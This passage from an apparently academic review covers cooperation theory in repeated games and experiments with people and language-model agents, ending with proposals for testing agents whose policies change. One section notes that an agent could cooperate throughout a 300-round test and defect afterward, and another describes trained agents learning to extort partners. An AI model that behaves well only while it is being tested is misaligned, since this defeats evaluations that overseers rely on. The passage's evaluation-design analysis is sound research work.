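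Purifiability may therefore be a better substitute for stationarity than strictness, which excludes the pattern altogether. But a uniqueness proof would also have to exclude every other fully cooperative equilibrium, and purifiability gives no obvious reason to reject rules that depend on the date. Under the amnesty rule, for instance, most choices have a clear payoff advantage in the cases checked earlier, so small private differences in payoffs would not change them. None of the three criteria has yet been shown to restore uniqueness when players may use any strategy.

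### Experiments with people

People cooperated 30% to 50% of the time in Gong and Yang's offensive game, compared with 50% to 75% in other experiments with changing partners, run by Engelmann and Fischbacher, Molleman and co-authors, and Swakman and co-authors. Heller and Mohlin report that people in those other experiments typically cooperated more when they saw more past actions or learned something about the partner's past opponents.

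Gong and Yang's game is acute as well as offensive, since g is 0.8 and (l + 1)/2 is 0.7. Either feature could explain the lower rate. Their participants also saw what the partner knew when choosing each past action, and none of the four records in the table includes that information.

None of these experiments can support the uniqueness claim, because it doesn't apply to the games they used. In theory, many cooperative patterns are possible when g = l, and none are possible in offensive games with records of actions. Testing the claim would require a game with l greater than g.

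Such a test would also need a population that cooperates nearly all the time, because the theorem covers only equilibria close to full cooperation. If people defect in 25% of rounds and see three past actions, only about 42% of samples show no defection, and the theorem doesn't predict how players should respond. In a population that does cooperate nearly all the time, the informative records, which show defections, are rare. With 1% committed players in the example with q = 1/6, players see exactly one defection in about 1.5% of encounters and two in about 0.25%. Heller and Mohlin suggest experiments with at least ten people and fifty rounds. An experiment of that minimum size would produce 500 decisions, with about seven or eight following one observed defection and about one following two.

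Heller and Mohlin therefore make only a modest prediction for laboratory experiments. They expect people to defect more often after seeing more defections, with a substantial increase between zero and two. The same pattern would appear if the chance of defecting rose steadily with each observed defection, or if people simply disliked cheaters.

Varying l with g fixed would be more informative, because a higher l should hinder cooperation between fixed partners and help it between changing ones. According to work that Heller and Mohlin cite, fixed partners are more likely to cooperate when δ exceeds (g + l)/(g + l + 1). With g = 1, raising l from 0.5 to 3 raises this threshold from 0.6 to 0.8. With changing partners, the same increase turns an offensive game into a defensive one, where full cooperation is possible if people see at least two of a stranger's past actions. Opposite effects in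 the two settings would support the account of why strangers punish, though other patterns of punishment could also produce them.

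## What experiments with AI agents show about cooperation and changing policies

The theorems so far concern players who choose a strategy and keep to it. An AI agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, can change in several ways, and the theory still covers some of these changes.

A language-model agent usually receives the history of play as input, including its own past moves and often the round number. Its behaviour can therefore depend on the round number and its own past moves even though nobody has altered the model. In game theory, this is a single strategy from the unrestricted set. The same is true of in-context learning, in which an agent works out during a game what kind of partner it has and adjusts its play without any change to its parameters.

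Training alters the parameters, so the same history can lead to a different action after an update. A strategy, as the theory defines it, therefore describes the agent only between updates. An agent with frozen parameters resembles a committed player, because it follows the same rule whether or not the rule gives it a good payoff. But if the rule is to look for the action with the highest payoff given the history, the agent may behave like a normal player.

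### Language models with fixed and changing partners

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test how language models behave when they keep the same partner and when they don't. Their agents are Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. The prompt tells each agent to maximise its own points and gives the actions neutral labels such as A0 and A1.

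The agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public-goods game, the trust game and the traveler's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the proceeds. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5, and whoever names the lower number gains at the other's expense.

Tewolde and colleagues compare one-shot play with four mechanisms that could make cooperation worthwhile:

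- Repetition: the agents keep the same partner, and each round has an 80% chance of leading to another. They see the last three rounds.
- Reputation: the agents meet a randomly chosen partner each round and see that partner's last three rounds. A longer version also shows what the partner's earlier partners had experienced, and so on.
- Mediation: the agents can delegate their choice to a mediator with a public plan, such as cooperating only if everyone delegates.
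- Contracts: the agents can agree on payments to each other that depend on their actions.

The agents themselves propose the mediators and contracts and vote on them. The table shows average payoffs on a scale from universal defection (0%) to full cooperation (100%). In this Prisoner's Dilemma, g = l = 1, so the percentage is also the rate of cooperation.

| Condition | Prisoner's Dilemma | All four games |
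|---|---|---|
| One-shot play | 10% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 59% |
| Reputation, partner's own rounds | 41% | 32% |
| Reputation, longer version | 36% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 80% |

In one-shot play, nearly all the cooperation came from GPT-4o, the oldest model. The cooperation rate in the Prisoner's Dilemma rose to 77% when agents played repeatedly with the same partner, but was only about half that when partners changed, even though the agents could see records.

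The existence of equilibria cannot explain the difference. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support cooperation in equilibrium if players are patient enough, and universal defection remains an equilibrium under each. The agents' written reasoning suggests that they found it harder to predict strangers. Under reputation, 58% of their justifications mentioned uncertainty about what other players intended, a higher share than under any other mechanism.

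How the agents punished may also have contributed. Under reputation, they defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round. In Heller and Mohlin's pattern, each defection by a normal player provokes fewer than one further defection on average, so punishment dies out. Here the next partner was very likely to defect, and the two partners after that could still see the original defection. Some of these partners would have defected anyway, but a single defection may well have led to more than one other.

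When partners changed and the agents saw only the partner's own past rounds, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 54% to 32% as the continuation probability rose from 0.7 to 0.9. This conflicts with Heller and Mohlin's model with a first round, in which patience makes cooperation easier. Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination only three times, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

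The longer version of the record also led to less cooperation than the shorter one. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that language models handle long, complicated histories badly. Heller and Mohlin find that extra information can prevent cooperation too, but in their model this happens because players use it in their own interest.

These experiments cannot test the uniqueness theorem. With g = l = 1, the game lies on the border between offensive and defensive games, where many cooperative patterns are possible. It also lies on the border between mild and acute games, since (l + 1)/2 = 1. The agents could use their own past and the date, and there were no committed players.

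### What a conversation changes

Cooperation can fail with a fixed partner too if a player doesn't know what to expect. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 180 people played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against GPT-5.2 and another 54 played each other. Each person played seven repeated games with a continuation probability of 0.8. The payoffs make g about 0.54 and l about 1.31, so the game is defensive.

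The people who faced GPT-5.2 knew that their partner was an AI. They kept the same partner throughout each repeated game, but Anwar and Georgalos reset the model between games, so nobody could carry a reputation from one game to the next.

Without chat, both players cooperated in 45.3% of rounds. A chat before the first round of each game raised this to 81.2%, and chatting before every round raised it only slightly further, to 83.2%. The participants themselves cooperated a little more often, in 49%, 84% and 85% of rounds respectively.

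Even without chat, GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least 98% of games, and tit for tat described its play better than any other strategy that Anwar and Georgalos considered. The model therefore behaved much like the committed player in Kreps and colleagues' theory. Against tit for tat with these payoffs, always defecting earns about 0.31 a round and cooperating earns 1. Yet Anwar and Georgalos estimate that about 40% of participants always defected when they could not chat, and almost none did when they could.

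The most likely explanation is that participants did not know how cooperative the model would be until they talked to it. Kreps and colleagues' argument shows why a player who already believes a partner may be playing tit for tat should cooperate, and in this experiment one conversation was enough to create that belief.

With chat before every round, people and GPT-5.2 cooperated with each other more often than pairs of people did (83.2% of rounds compared with 69.0%). By the last three games, the gap had narrowed and was no longer statistically significant. The human pairs had shorter chats (40 seconds instead of 120) and played in a different laboratory.

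Estimates suggest that participants often played tit for tat against people, while unconditional cooperation was their most common strategy against the AI when they could chat before every round. However, when two players always cooperate, their choices show little about how either would respond to a defection, and Anwar and Georgalos acknowledge that their estimates cannot cleanly separate tit for tat from unconditional cooperation.

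### Agents that learn from a mixture of partners

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn from their payoffs, which GPT-5.2 did not do during the experiment. The agents are small neural networks trained on 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, and each updates its parameters to increase only its own payoff. When two agents learn only from playing each other, they end up defecting.

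Weis and colleagues obtain cooperation by varying the agents' partners. A learning agent plays half of its games against another learning agent and half against fixed agents with memory-one strategies chosen uniformly at random. The learning agent isn't told which kind of partner it has, so it must infer this from the moves.

A player benefits from identifying its partner because the fixed agents differ so much. On average, they cooperate as much with a player who always defects as with one who always cooperates, so a player who treated them all alike would do best to defect. But some of them cooperate more when their partner does, and a player who recognises these agents can earn more by cooperating with them.

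To find out how this leads to cooperation, Weis and colleagues separated the process into stages:

1. They trained an agent only against the fixed agents. It learned to identify its partner within a game and move towards a best reply.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, steering its adaptable partner into cooperating on terms that gave the new agent the larger share of the payoff.
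3. They let two agents that had learned extortion train against each other. Each one's attempts to steer its partner pushed the other towards cooperation, first within a game and then, through updates to their parameters, across games.

In the mixed training, the fixed agents keep the learners adaptable, which gives the learners a reason to try to influence each other. The result held for two learning algorithms, with ten training runs for each condition.

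Weis and colleagues ran two comparisons that removed the need to identify partners, and cooperation collapsed in both. In one, they left out the fixed agents. In the other, they kept the mix of fixed agents and learners but told each agent at the start whether its partner was another learner, or gave it the fixed partner's exact strategy. Agents with this information could respond to fixed partners without having to adapt to other learners, and they defected against the learners.

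The second comparison resembles Kreps and colleagues' 1982 model, in which cooperation also depends on uncertainty about whether a partner is committed. In both cases, the partner stays the same throughout a game of fixed length. But a normal player in the model imitates tit for tat because this is optimal given the other player's beliefs, whereas these agents come to cooperate by learning things in a particular order. The fixed agents also take part in half of all training games, while the committed type in the model can be very rare.

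Results from this mixture may not generalise. In Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem, the outcome depends on which committed type is possible, so the learners might learn something other than cooperation from different fixed agents. The experiment also provides little evidence about changing partners, because the agent has 100 rounds to study the same partner in each game.

### Holding on to cooperation when a partner is erratic

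Learning can also destroy cooperation after agents have reached it. *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in the Stag Hunt. Each player chooses between hunting stag, which succeeds only if both players do it, and hunting hare, which gives the same payoff whatever the other does. In one of the paper's examples, each player gets 5 if both hunt stag, a player who hunts hare gets 2, and a player who hunts stag alone gets −5.

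Unlike in a Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting against a cooperator in this game lowers a player's own payoff (on the scale used for the Prisoner's Dilemma, g would be −1 and l would be 7/3). Cooperation therefore requires no punishment, but players must be confident in each other, because hunting stag is better only if the partner does so with a probability of more than 70%.

Learning agents can undermine this confidence. An agent that is still exploring sometimes hunts hare, and its partner may respond by hunting stag less often. If the probability of hunting stag falls below 70%, further learning makes both agents more likely to hunt hare.

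Making the agents more cautious about their payoffs doesn't help them cooperate, because hare is the safe choice. If an agent subtracts a tenth of the standard deviation from the average payoff of each action, it needs its partner to hunt stag with a probability of about 74%, instead of 70%, before it will hunt stag itself.

Ganguly and colleagues propose making the agent cautious about what it learns. If p is its running estimate of how often the partner hunts stag, they multiply every update that follows a stag hunt by

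1/(1 + βp(1 − p)),

where β sets the strength of the correction. The updates shrink most when the partner is least predictable.

For example, suppose an agent has been earning 5 a round and its partner's probability of hunting stag drops to 65%. Stag now pays 1.5 on average, which is 3.5 below the agent's past average, while hare pays 2, which is 3 below it. An ordinary learning agent would shift towards hare. With β = 1, the correction reduces stag's shortfall to about 2.9, which is smaller than hare's, so the agent keeps hunting stag. This effect weakens as the agent's past average falls, and it disappears once that average equals what the agent currently earns.

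The evidence for the method is weak. Under the formula Ganguly and colleagues derive, β = 1 lowers the critical probability in this example from 70% to about 68%, but they list a prediction of 58%. In their main experiment, an agent with β = 1 learned to hunt stag steadily, while an agent trained with a standard algorithm did so about 63% of the time. In another test, agents with β of 1 or 2 fell to about 50% when the partner was very noisy, while agents with no correction stayed above 90%. The two tests are hard to reconcile because they use "risk-averse" for opposite signs of β.

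The partner in the main experiment did not learn either. Its probabilities changed at random at every step, whatever the agent did. If the random draw treated both actions alike, the partner hunted stag half of the time on average. With the payoffs above, hunting stag would then earn 0 on average and hunting hare would earn 2, so an agent would do worse by continuing to hunt stag.

In the theory's terms, this partner is a single committed player who chooses at random, so an agent cannot build a reputation with it or deter it from defecting. The experiment tests how persistent an agent is when its partner is unpredictable, but does not show whether two learning agents would keep cooperating.

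### When better-paid policies replace worse ones

Even if no model changes, a population of agents can change because users switch to the models that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulate this by starting with equal shares of their six agents and letting the more successful ones spread for 1,000 steps. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma rises from 77% to 98% with a fixed partner, but falls from 10% to zero in one-shot play. They couldn't use this method when partners change, because it requires a separate payoff for each combination of models.

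Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) studies selection among strategies that language models write in advance. GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three prompt styles. The models then turned these strategies into programs, which played 1,000-round matches in an offensive game with g = 1 and l = 0.5.

The simulated population has twelve members. Each has one of the three attitudes and uses a randomly chosen program with that attitude in every match. Members with higher payoffs reproduce more often, and their offspring replace others until only one attitude is left.

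With four members of each kind at the start, the cooperative attitude took over most often for ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. The aggressive attitude took over between 2% and 27% of the time. When each action had a 10% chance of being reversed by mistake, the aggressive attitude took over more often for all twelve combinations, between 14% and 40% of the time.

Changing the prompt could matter as much as mistakes did. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its strategies before the matches, the aggressive strategies' share of victories when there were no mistakes rose from 2% to 23%. The rewritten aggressive programs cooperated more and earned almost as much as the cooperative ones. A developer can therefore change which policies survive by changing only the instructions.

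This experiment resembles the evolutionary models for two fixed players, because the partners in each match are fixed and the programs can use the whole history. But it leaves out mutation. A simulation stops as soon as one attitude has taken over, which rules out the indirect invasions that García and van Veelen found undermine every cooperative strategy.

Chance also decided many of the contests. With one of the prompts, the cooperative and neutral programs from Gemini 2.5 Flash always cooperated with each other and earned the same payoffs in those matches. The cooperative attitude won 49% of the simulations and the neutral one 48%. Ties like this allow a population of tit for tat to drift towards always cooperate.

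Larger populations may behave differently. Zúñiga Bolívar reports that Willis and co-authors simulated hundreds of agents under cultural evolution and found that newer models led to worse outcomes. Developers have since released successors to most of the models in these experiments, so the exact rates may not hold for current models.

### Committed agents in a population of language models

Heller and Mohlin's theorems address populations with changing partners and a known share of committed agents, but none of these experiments tests that case with language models. Weis and colleagues' fixed agents are the closest to committed players, but they play neural networks in long games with one partner. Zúñiga Bolívar's aggressive programs also follow fixed rules, but they disappear if they earn too little, whereas committed players remain whatever they earn.

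*CoopEval* includes something similar by accident. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the one-shot games. It sometimes correctly identified the best action in its written reasoning but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". This behavior is close to that of the committed player in Heller and Mohlin's example with q = 1/6, who cooperates half the time regardless of the partner's record.

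One such agent among six is far more than the vanishing share that their theorems assume. Suppose one partner in six always chose at random, and the other agents saw three of each partner's past actions and defected only if at least two were defections. The other agents would defect in at least one round in twelve just from punishing the random player. As a result, about 23% of their three-action records would contain a defection, even if they never tried to exploit anyone.

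## How to test cooperation in an agent whose policy can change

The theorems describe strategies, but an experimenter sees only an agent's moves in the games it plays. *Heuristics in experiments with infinitely large strategy spaces* (2020) points out that several strategies can lead to the same history, so no one can determine an opponent's full strategy by observing its moves. To identify a language model's strategy, researchers must make an assumption about the kind of rule it follows.

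### Matching play to known strategies

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large play 1,800 Prisoner's Dilemmas, which the models knew would last ten rounds each. The researchers ran the games in five languages and multiplied the payoffs by 0.1, 1 or 10, which leaves g at 0.5 and l at 1. They then used a classifier to label each player's moves as always cooperate, always defect, tit for tat, or win-stay lose-shift.

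The classifier is a small neural network that processes a game round by round. It was trained on 10,000 artificial games in which one of the four strategies faced a random opponent. Some of these games had a 5% chance of a mistake in each round. The classifier was about 98% accurate on artificial games of this kind. Its score fell to 0.83, where 1 is perfect, when a fifth strategy was added to the options.

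Playing against a random opponent soon shows how the four strategies differ. Language models often settle into steady cooperation or steady defection, where the strategies look alike. About 24% of the players whom Huynh and colleagues could label with confidence fitted more than one strategy, and the researchers counted these players once under each one. Tit for tat and win-stay, lose-shift together make up 45% of the resulting entries, but the figures imply that almost three quarters of the tit-for-tat entries come from players who also fitted another strategy.

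Other ways of counting strategies give very different shares. As a check, Huynh and colleagues fitted a model in which a player can switch between the four strategies during a game. In that model, the two conditional strategies have a combined share of only 17% to 22%, depending on the payoffs. For three smaller models, the share of tit for tat is about 41% with the classifier and under 3% with strict rules. The main finding depends less on the method, because both methods show less unconditional defection when the payoffs are multiplied by 1 or 10 than by 0.1.

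None of the four strategies depends on the round number. A player who cooperates with a cooperative partner for nine rounds and defects in the tenth fits none of the strict rules, and a classifier trained on games with mistakes would probably treat that defection as a mistake. The switching model allows for change, but it assumes the same 10% chance of a switch in every round.

### Asking for a response to each outcome

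In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) asked the models directly for their next move, after describing the game in neutral terms and reporting what both players did in the previous round. They asked 50 times for each possible outcome of the previous round and 50 times for the first round, with payoffs that make g = 1 and l = 0.5. The table shows how many of each 50 answers were to cooperate.

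| Model | First round | After both cooperated | After only the partner defected | After only the model defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 |

GPT-4o's answers match grim trigger exactly. Claude Sonnet 4's match a strategy called Forgiver, which defects only after a round in which its partner defected and it did not. Two copies of any of these models would cooperate almost all the time once they had started cooperating, so ordinary games between them would provide little evidence about the behavior in the last three columns.

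The answers amount to a memory-one strategy, so Pal and colleagues can calculate how it would do against opponents the model has never played. The calculation applies to a model that sees only the previous round. When they showed the models two rounds, Claude Sonnet 4 still cooperated after mutual cooperation in most cases, but never (0 of 50) if its partner alone had defected in the round before that. When GPT-5 saw one round, it never cooperated after its partner alone had defected. When it saw two, it cooperated after such a defection in 46 of 50 cases if it had been the lone defector in the round before that, as if it accepted the punishment.

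Researchers can also let a model play whole games and compute how often it cooperates after each outcome of the previous round. Pal and colleagues object to treating these rates as a strategy when the model could see a longer history, as in a study by Payne and Alloui-Cros. In that case, the rates can depend on the partner's behavior as well as the model's strategy. For example, an agent that forgives a partner's first defection and punishes all later ones cooperates after 50% of defections if the partner defects twice in a game, but after 20% if the partner defects five times.

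Asking people has its own weakness, because they may answer a hypothetical question differently from how they play. According to *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026), earlier experiments with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma found similar strategies either way. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) found a small difference in a game where two players take turns deciding whether to stop. On average, play ended at step 4.00 when people stated a condensed plan in advance and at step 3.86 when they decided as they went along. A complete plan gave almost the same result as deciding along the way.

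Pal and colleagues also ran live games of ten rounds, but these could not be used to check most of the table because no model ever had to respond to a defection. When the models were told only that there would be at least ten rounds, they all cooperated in every round. When they were told that there would be exactly ten, only GPT-5 defected, and only in the last round.

### Three hundred rounds without a defection

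The next two calculations do not come from these studies. Suppose an agent plays 300 rounds and never defects. If it defected independently in each round with the same probability p, the chance of seeing no defections would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls below 5% once p exceeds about 1%, so a tester could report with 95% confidence that the agent defects in at most 1% of rounds.

An agent that cooperates through round 300 and defects in every later round produces the same data in the first 300 rounds as an agent that always cooperates. Its defection rate after round 300 is 100%, and no statistical correction can recover that rate from the earlier rounds.

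Such agents are plausible. A tester who looked only at the first nine rounds of GPT-5's ten-round games would see perfect cooperation, however many games there were. Pal and colleagues also describe an experiment in which the language model Llama 2 played against a partner who always defected and began to cooperate unconditionally after round 50, a change that a 50-round test would have missed.

Observations may not be independent even if the policy never changes. If the 300 rounds come from 30 games of ten rounds, and the agent in effect decides at the start of each game whether to defect in it, there are only 30 independent observations. The upper limit is then 9.5% of games. Asking one question 300 times at settings that make the output nearly deterministic is worse, because the answers are close to a single observation. They show that the agent is consistent on that prompt but are little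 evidence of how it would respond to others.

Even when the assumptions hold, an agent can stay within a limit of 1% per round and still be likely to defect in a long game. An agent that defects in 1% of rounds has about a 95% chance of defecting at least once in the next 300, and a single defection is enough to end cooperation with a grim-trigger partner.

### Waiting for defections

The other calculation concerns how an agent responds to defection, which is almost never visible when two agents are cooperating. A tester can pair the agent with a partner who defects at random. Suppose the tester wants 30 cases in which the partner defected in both of the last two rounds.

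| Partner defects in | Chance of two defections in a given pair of rounds | Pairs needed for 30 cases on average | Pairs needed for a 95% chance of at least 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of rounds | 0.0025 | 12,000 | about 15,800 |
| 50% of rounds | 0.25 | 120 | about 155 |

The second partner is a hundred times as efficient, but it tests something different. A double defection with the first partner usually interrupts a long run of cooperation, whereas with the second it comes amid constant defection, and an agent that can see the whole history may already have concluded that its partner is acting at random. The two tests are interchangeable only if the agent ignores everything before the last two rounds, and whether it does is one of the open questions.

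A scripted partner avoids the long wait. For example, it could cooperate for ten rounds, defect twice and then cooperate again, so 30 games of 15 rounds would give 30 cases in 450 rounds. However, all 30 cases would follow much the same history, and the tester would have to write another script for each further history they want to test.

### What to vary

Heller and Mohlin's results suggest what a fuller test should include, although they don't propose the design below.

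The first step is to choose the agent's partners. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) and *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) both use four fixed partners: tit for tat, always cooperate, always defect and random play. An agent that always cooperates can't distinguish tit for tat from always cooperate, because both always cooperate with it. Always defect shows it only defection, so only random play would show it a mixture of the two. Committed partners must produce every possible observation, as in Heller and Mohlin's model, because the test can't measure how the agent responds to observations it never sees.

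Suppose the agent meets different partners over time and sees two past actions of each. A third of the partners defect in 10% of rounds, a third in 50% and a third in 90%, whatever the agent does. The table gives the immediate gain from defecting in the two standard examples.

| Defections seen | Share of encounters | Chance that the partner defects | Gain if g = 1, l = 3 | Gain if g = 2.3, l = 1.7 |
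|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.7% | 20% | 1.40 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 28.7% | 50% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 35.7% | 80% | 2.60 | 1.82 |

About 105 encounters would yield 30 cases of even the rarest record. But these partners ignore the agent's own record, so an agent that maximises its payoff would always defect if it met only them. The tester therefore has to add partners who punish a bad record. If the added partners mostly cooperate, a clean record becomes an even better sign, and the order of the rows stays the same.

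Suppose punishment lowers the agent's later payoff by 2 for each defection. In the defensive game, a payoff-maximising agent then cooperates with partners whose records show no defections and defects against those whose records show two. In the offensive game, it does the reverse. An agent that retaliates out of habit defects against partners with bad records in both games, so comparing its behaviour in the two games would show whether it is maximising its payoff or retaliating out of habit.

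The payoffs that Pal and colleagues and Huynh and colleagues chose don't allow this comparison. The main game of Pal and colleagues is offensive, and in the series where they varied the payoffs, g always equals l. The game of Huynh and colleagues is defensive at all three scales, because multiplying the payoffs changes neither g nor l. Changing one payoff is enough to turn an offensive game into a defensive one. With the raw payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 that Pal and colleagues used, lowering the lone cooperator's payoff from 0 to −5 keeps g at 1 and raises l from 0.5 to 3.

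The test should also include partners whose defections are misleading, such as one that repeats a cycle of two defections and one cooperation. An agent that only counts past defections will misjudge this partner.

The test should also include partners that can adapt. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, study tasks in which two agents share a payoff but must settle on one of several ways of working together. They argue that an agent trained only with inflexible partners learns to follow and never tries to steer its partner towards a better one. A test with only inflexible partners would likewise not show whether an agent exploits a partner it can influence.

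An agent's own record is harder to vary, because the agent creates it. Pal and colleagues told the models what they had supposedly done. A tester can instead reverse a few of the agent's moves at random during a live game, so that the agent sometimes has a real defection on its record that it didn't choose. The tester can then see whether the agent makes amends, as normal players do in Heller and Mohlin's equilibrium with unrestricted strategies.

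To test whether cooperation depends on the round, the tester can present the same recent history in round 5, round 50 and the last round. The tester can also vary whether the end of the game is known, uncertain or left unmentioned. Affonso (2026) reports in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* that Anthropic's frontier models cooperated 57% of the time in a known final round, while the newest Google models cooperated until that round and then always defected. In experiments by Pal and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o cooperated in the last of ten rounds but never in a game played only once, although defection has the same advantage in both.

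Tests should vary an agent's partners separately from the information it gets about them. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares fixed with shuffled partners over 100 rounds, but the models in the shuffled condition also got no history of their current opponent. Either change could therefore explain a difference between the conditions. Adding a condition with shuffled partners and visible histories would separate the two.

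The amount of history an agent sees can change its reasoning even when its behaviour stays the same. In an example from *The Memory Curse* (2026), a Llama 4 model that saw two past rounds reasoned about retaliation in the next one. When it saw 80 rounds, it cited the long record of cooperation and decided to keep things as they were. It cooperated in both cases, but the two kinds of reasoning might lead to different responses to a sudden defection.

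Small details of the set-up can affect the results too. In Pal and colleagues' experiments, adding the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" changed Claude Sonnet 4's strategy from Forgiver to always defect. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* keeps the game fixed and varies the persona, the wording of the instructions and the format of the history. Its simulations also record a defection when a model twice fails to give a readable answer, so a formatting problem could be mistaken for a choice to defect.

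### What a finite test can support

One can object that no test of this kind could be complete. A two-player game with two actions per player has 262,144 possible histories before the tenth round and about 3 × 10¹⁷ before the thirtieth. An agent could behave well in every history the tester tries and defect in the next one.

This is a good reason not to call an agent cooperative without qualification. A tester can still make a narrower claim about a particular version of a model with a given prompt, a stated set of partners and payoffs, and games of a certain length. Within those limits, the tester can report how often the agent defected after each type of history and the number of independent observations. To put an upper limit of 1% on the defection rate after a given type of history, the tester needs about 300 independent observations of that type with no defections.

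A cooperation result for one generation of a model is also poor evidence about the next. Affonso finds that average cooperation by OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over four generations, while average cooperation by Google's models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%.

Finite data can refute a simple rule more easily than they can confirm one. Two sets of 50 answers are enough to show that Claude Sonnet 4 uses the second-to-last round when it has access to that round, but no number of answers could show that a model with access to the whole history never uses the twentieth-to-last round.

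A developer can get around this by freezing the agent's parameters and restricting its input to a fixed prompt and the number of defections among two of its partner's past actions. Such an agent is stationary in Heller and Mohlin's sense, and testing it with zero, one and two defections covers everything it can do in that game. This guarantee holds only while the restriction is in place, so it doesn't apply to an agent with a memory, a clock or a log of earlier conversations.

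Researchers can also look at evidence other than an agent's moves, such as its written reasoning. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) has a reasoning model play 30 rounds against each of five fixed opponents without telling it when the game ends. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers estimate how likely the model thinks it is to be facing a given type of opponent and how likely the model is to defect. These estimates could reveal that an agent came close to defecting in a round where it cooperated, but they cover only the histories that occurred.

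### A cooperative agent and a stable population

A test of one agent measures its disposition, meaning what it does after a given history. The test doesn't show whether cooperation lasts in a population, because that depends on what other strategies would earn there.

An agent can have a strong disposition to cooperate and still make defection profitable for others, as in Claude Sonnet 4's answers. Two copies of Forgiver always cooperate and earn 1 a round. With g = 1, a player who always defects against Forgiver gets 2 and 0 in turn, because Forgiver returns to cooperation after each round of mutual defection. The defector's discounted average is 2/(1 + δ) a round, which is more than 1 at every δ below 1. The gain is tiny at δ = 0.99, where the average is 1.005, but large at δ = 0.5, where it is 1.33. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same answers in both cases. Grim trigger is less forgiving than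 Forgiver but is an equilibrium at δ = 0.99.

A single cooperation rate can also hide differences in how an agent treats its partners. In Zúñiga Bolívar's experiment, the cooperative programs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote cooperated 100% of the time with each other and about 9% of the time with aggressive programs, so their overall rate depends almost entirely on the mix of opponents.

The same problem arises for groups. The cooperation rate is 50% if every player cooperates at random half of the time, and also if half of the players always cooperate and the other half never do. A player's past moves predict their next move perfectly in the second group but not at all in the first. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) therefore compares networks of language models with a human experiment first on the overall rate of cooperation, and then on how individuals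 differ and respond to others.

Huynh and colleagues compare their models with a simulated population in which players copy successful strategies. When the payoffs are multiplied by 10, always defect makes up about 97% of the simulated population but only 18% of the language models' play. They attribute the gap to training and to human habits in the training data. But multiplying the payoffs leaves g and l unchanged and makes the simulated players copy success more strongly, while the language models were under no pressure to copy whoever earned more. The simulation therefore measures which strategies spread, and the experiment measures what the models tend to do.

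To test stability, the tester would fix the share of committed agents in a population and let the rest play until their behaviour settles. A few newcomers with a different policy would then join, such as agents that always defect, never punish, or punish more than the others. If any newcomer earns more than the residents, then users or developers who look at payoffs have a reason to switch to its policy, however cooperative each resident was when tested alone. The tester should repeat this with several shares of committed agents, since Heller and Mohlin's results concern a share close to zero and a real population may have a much larger one.
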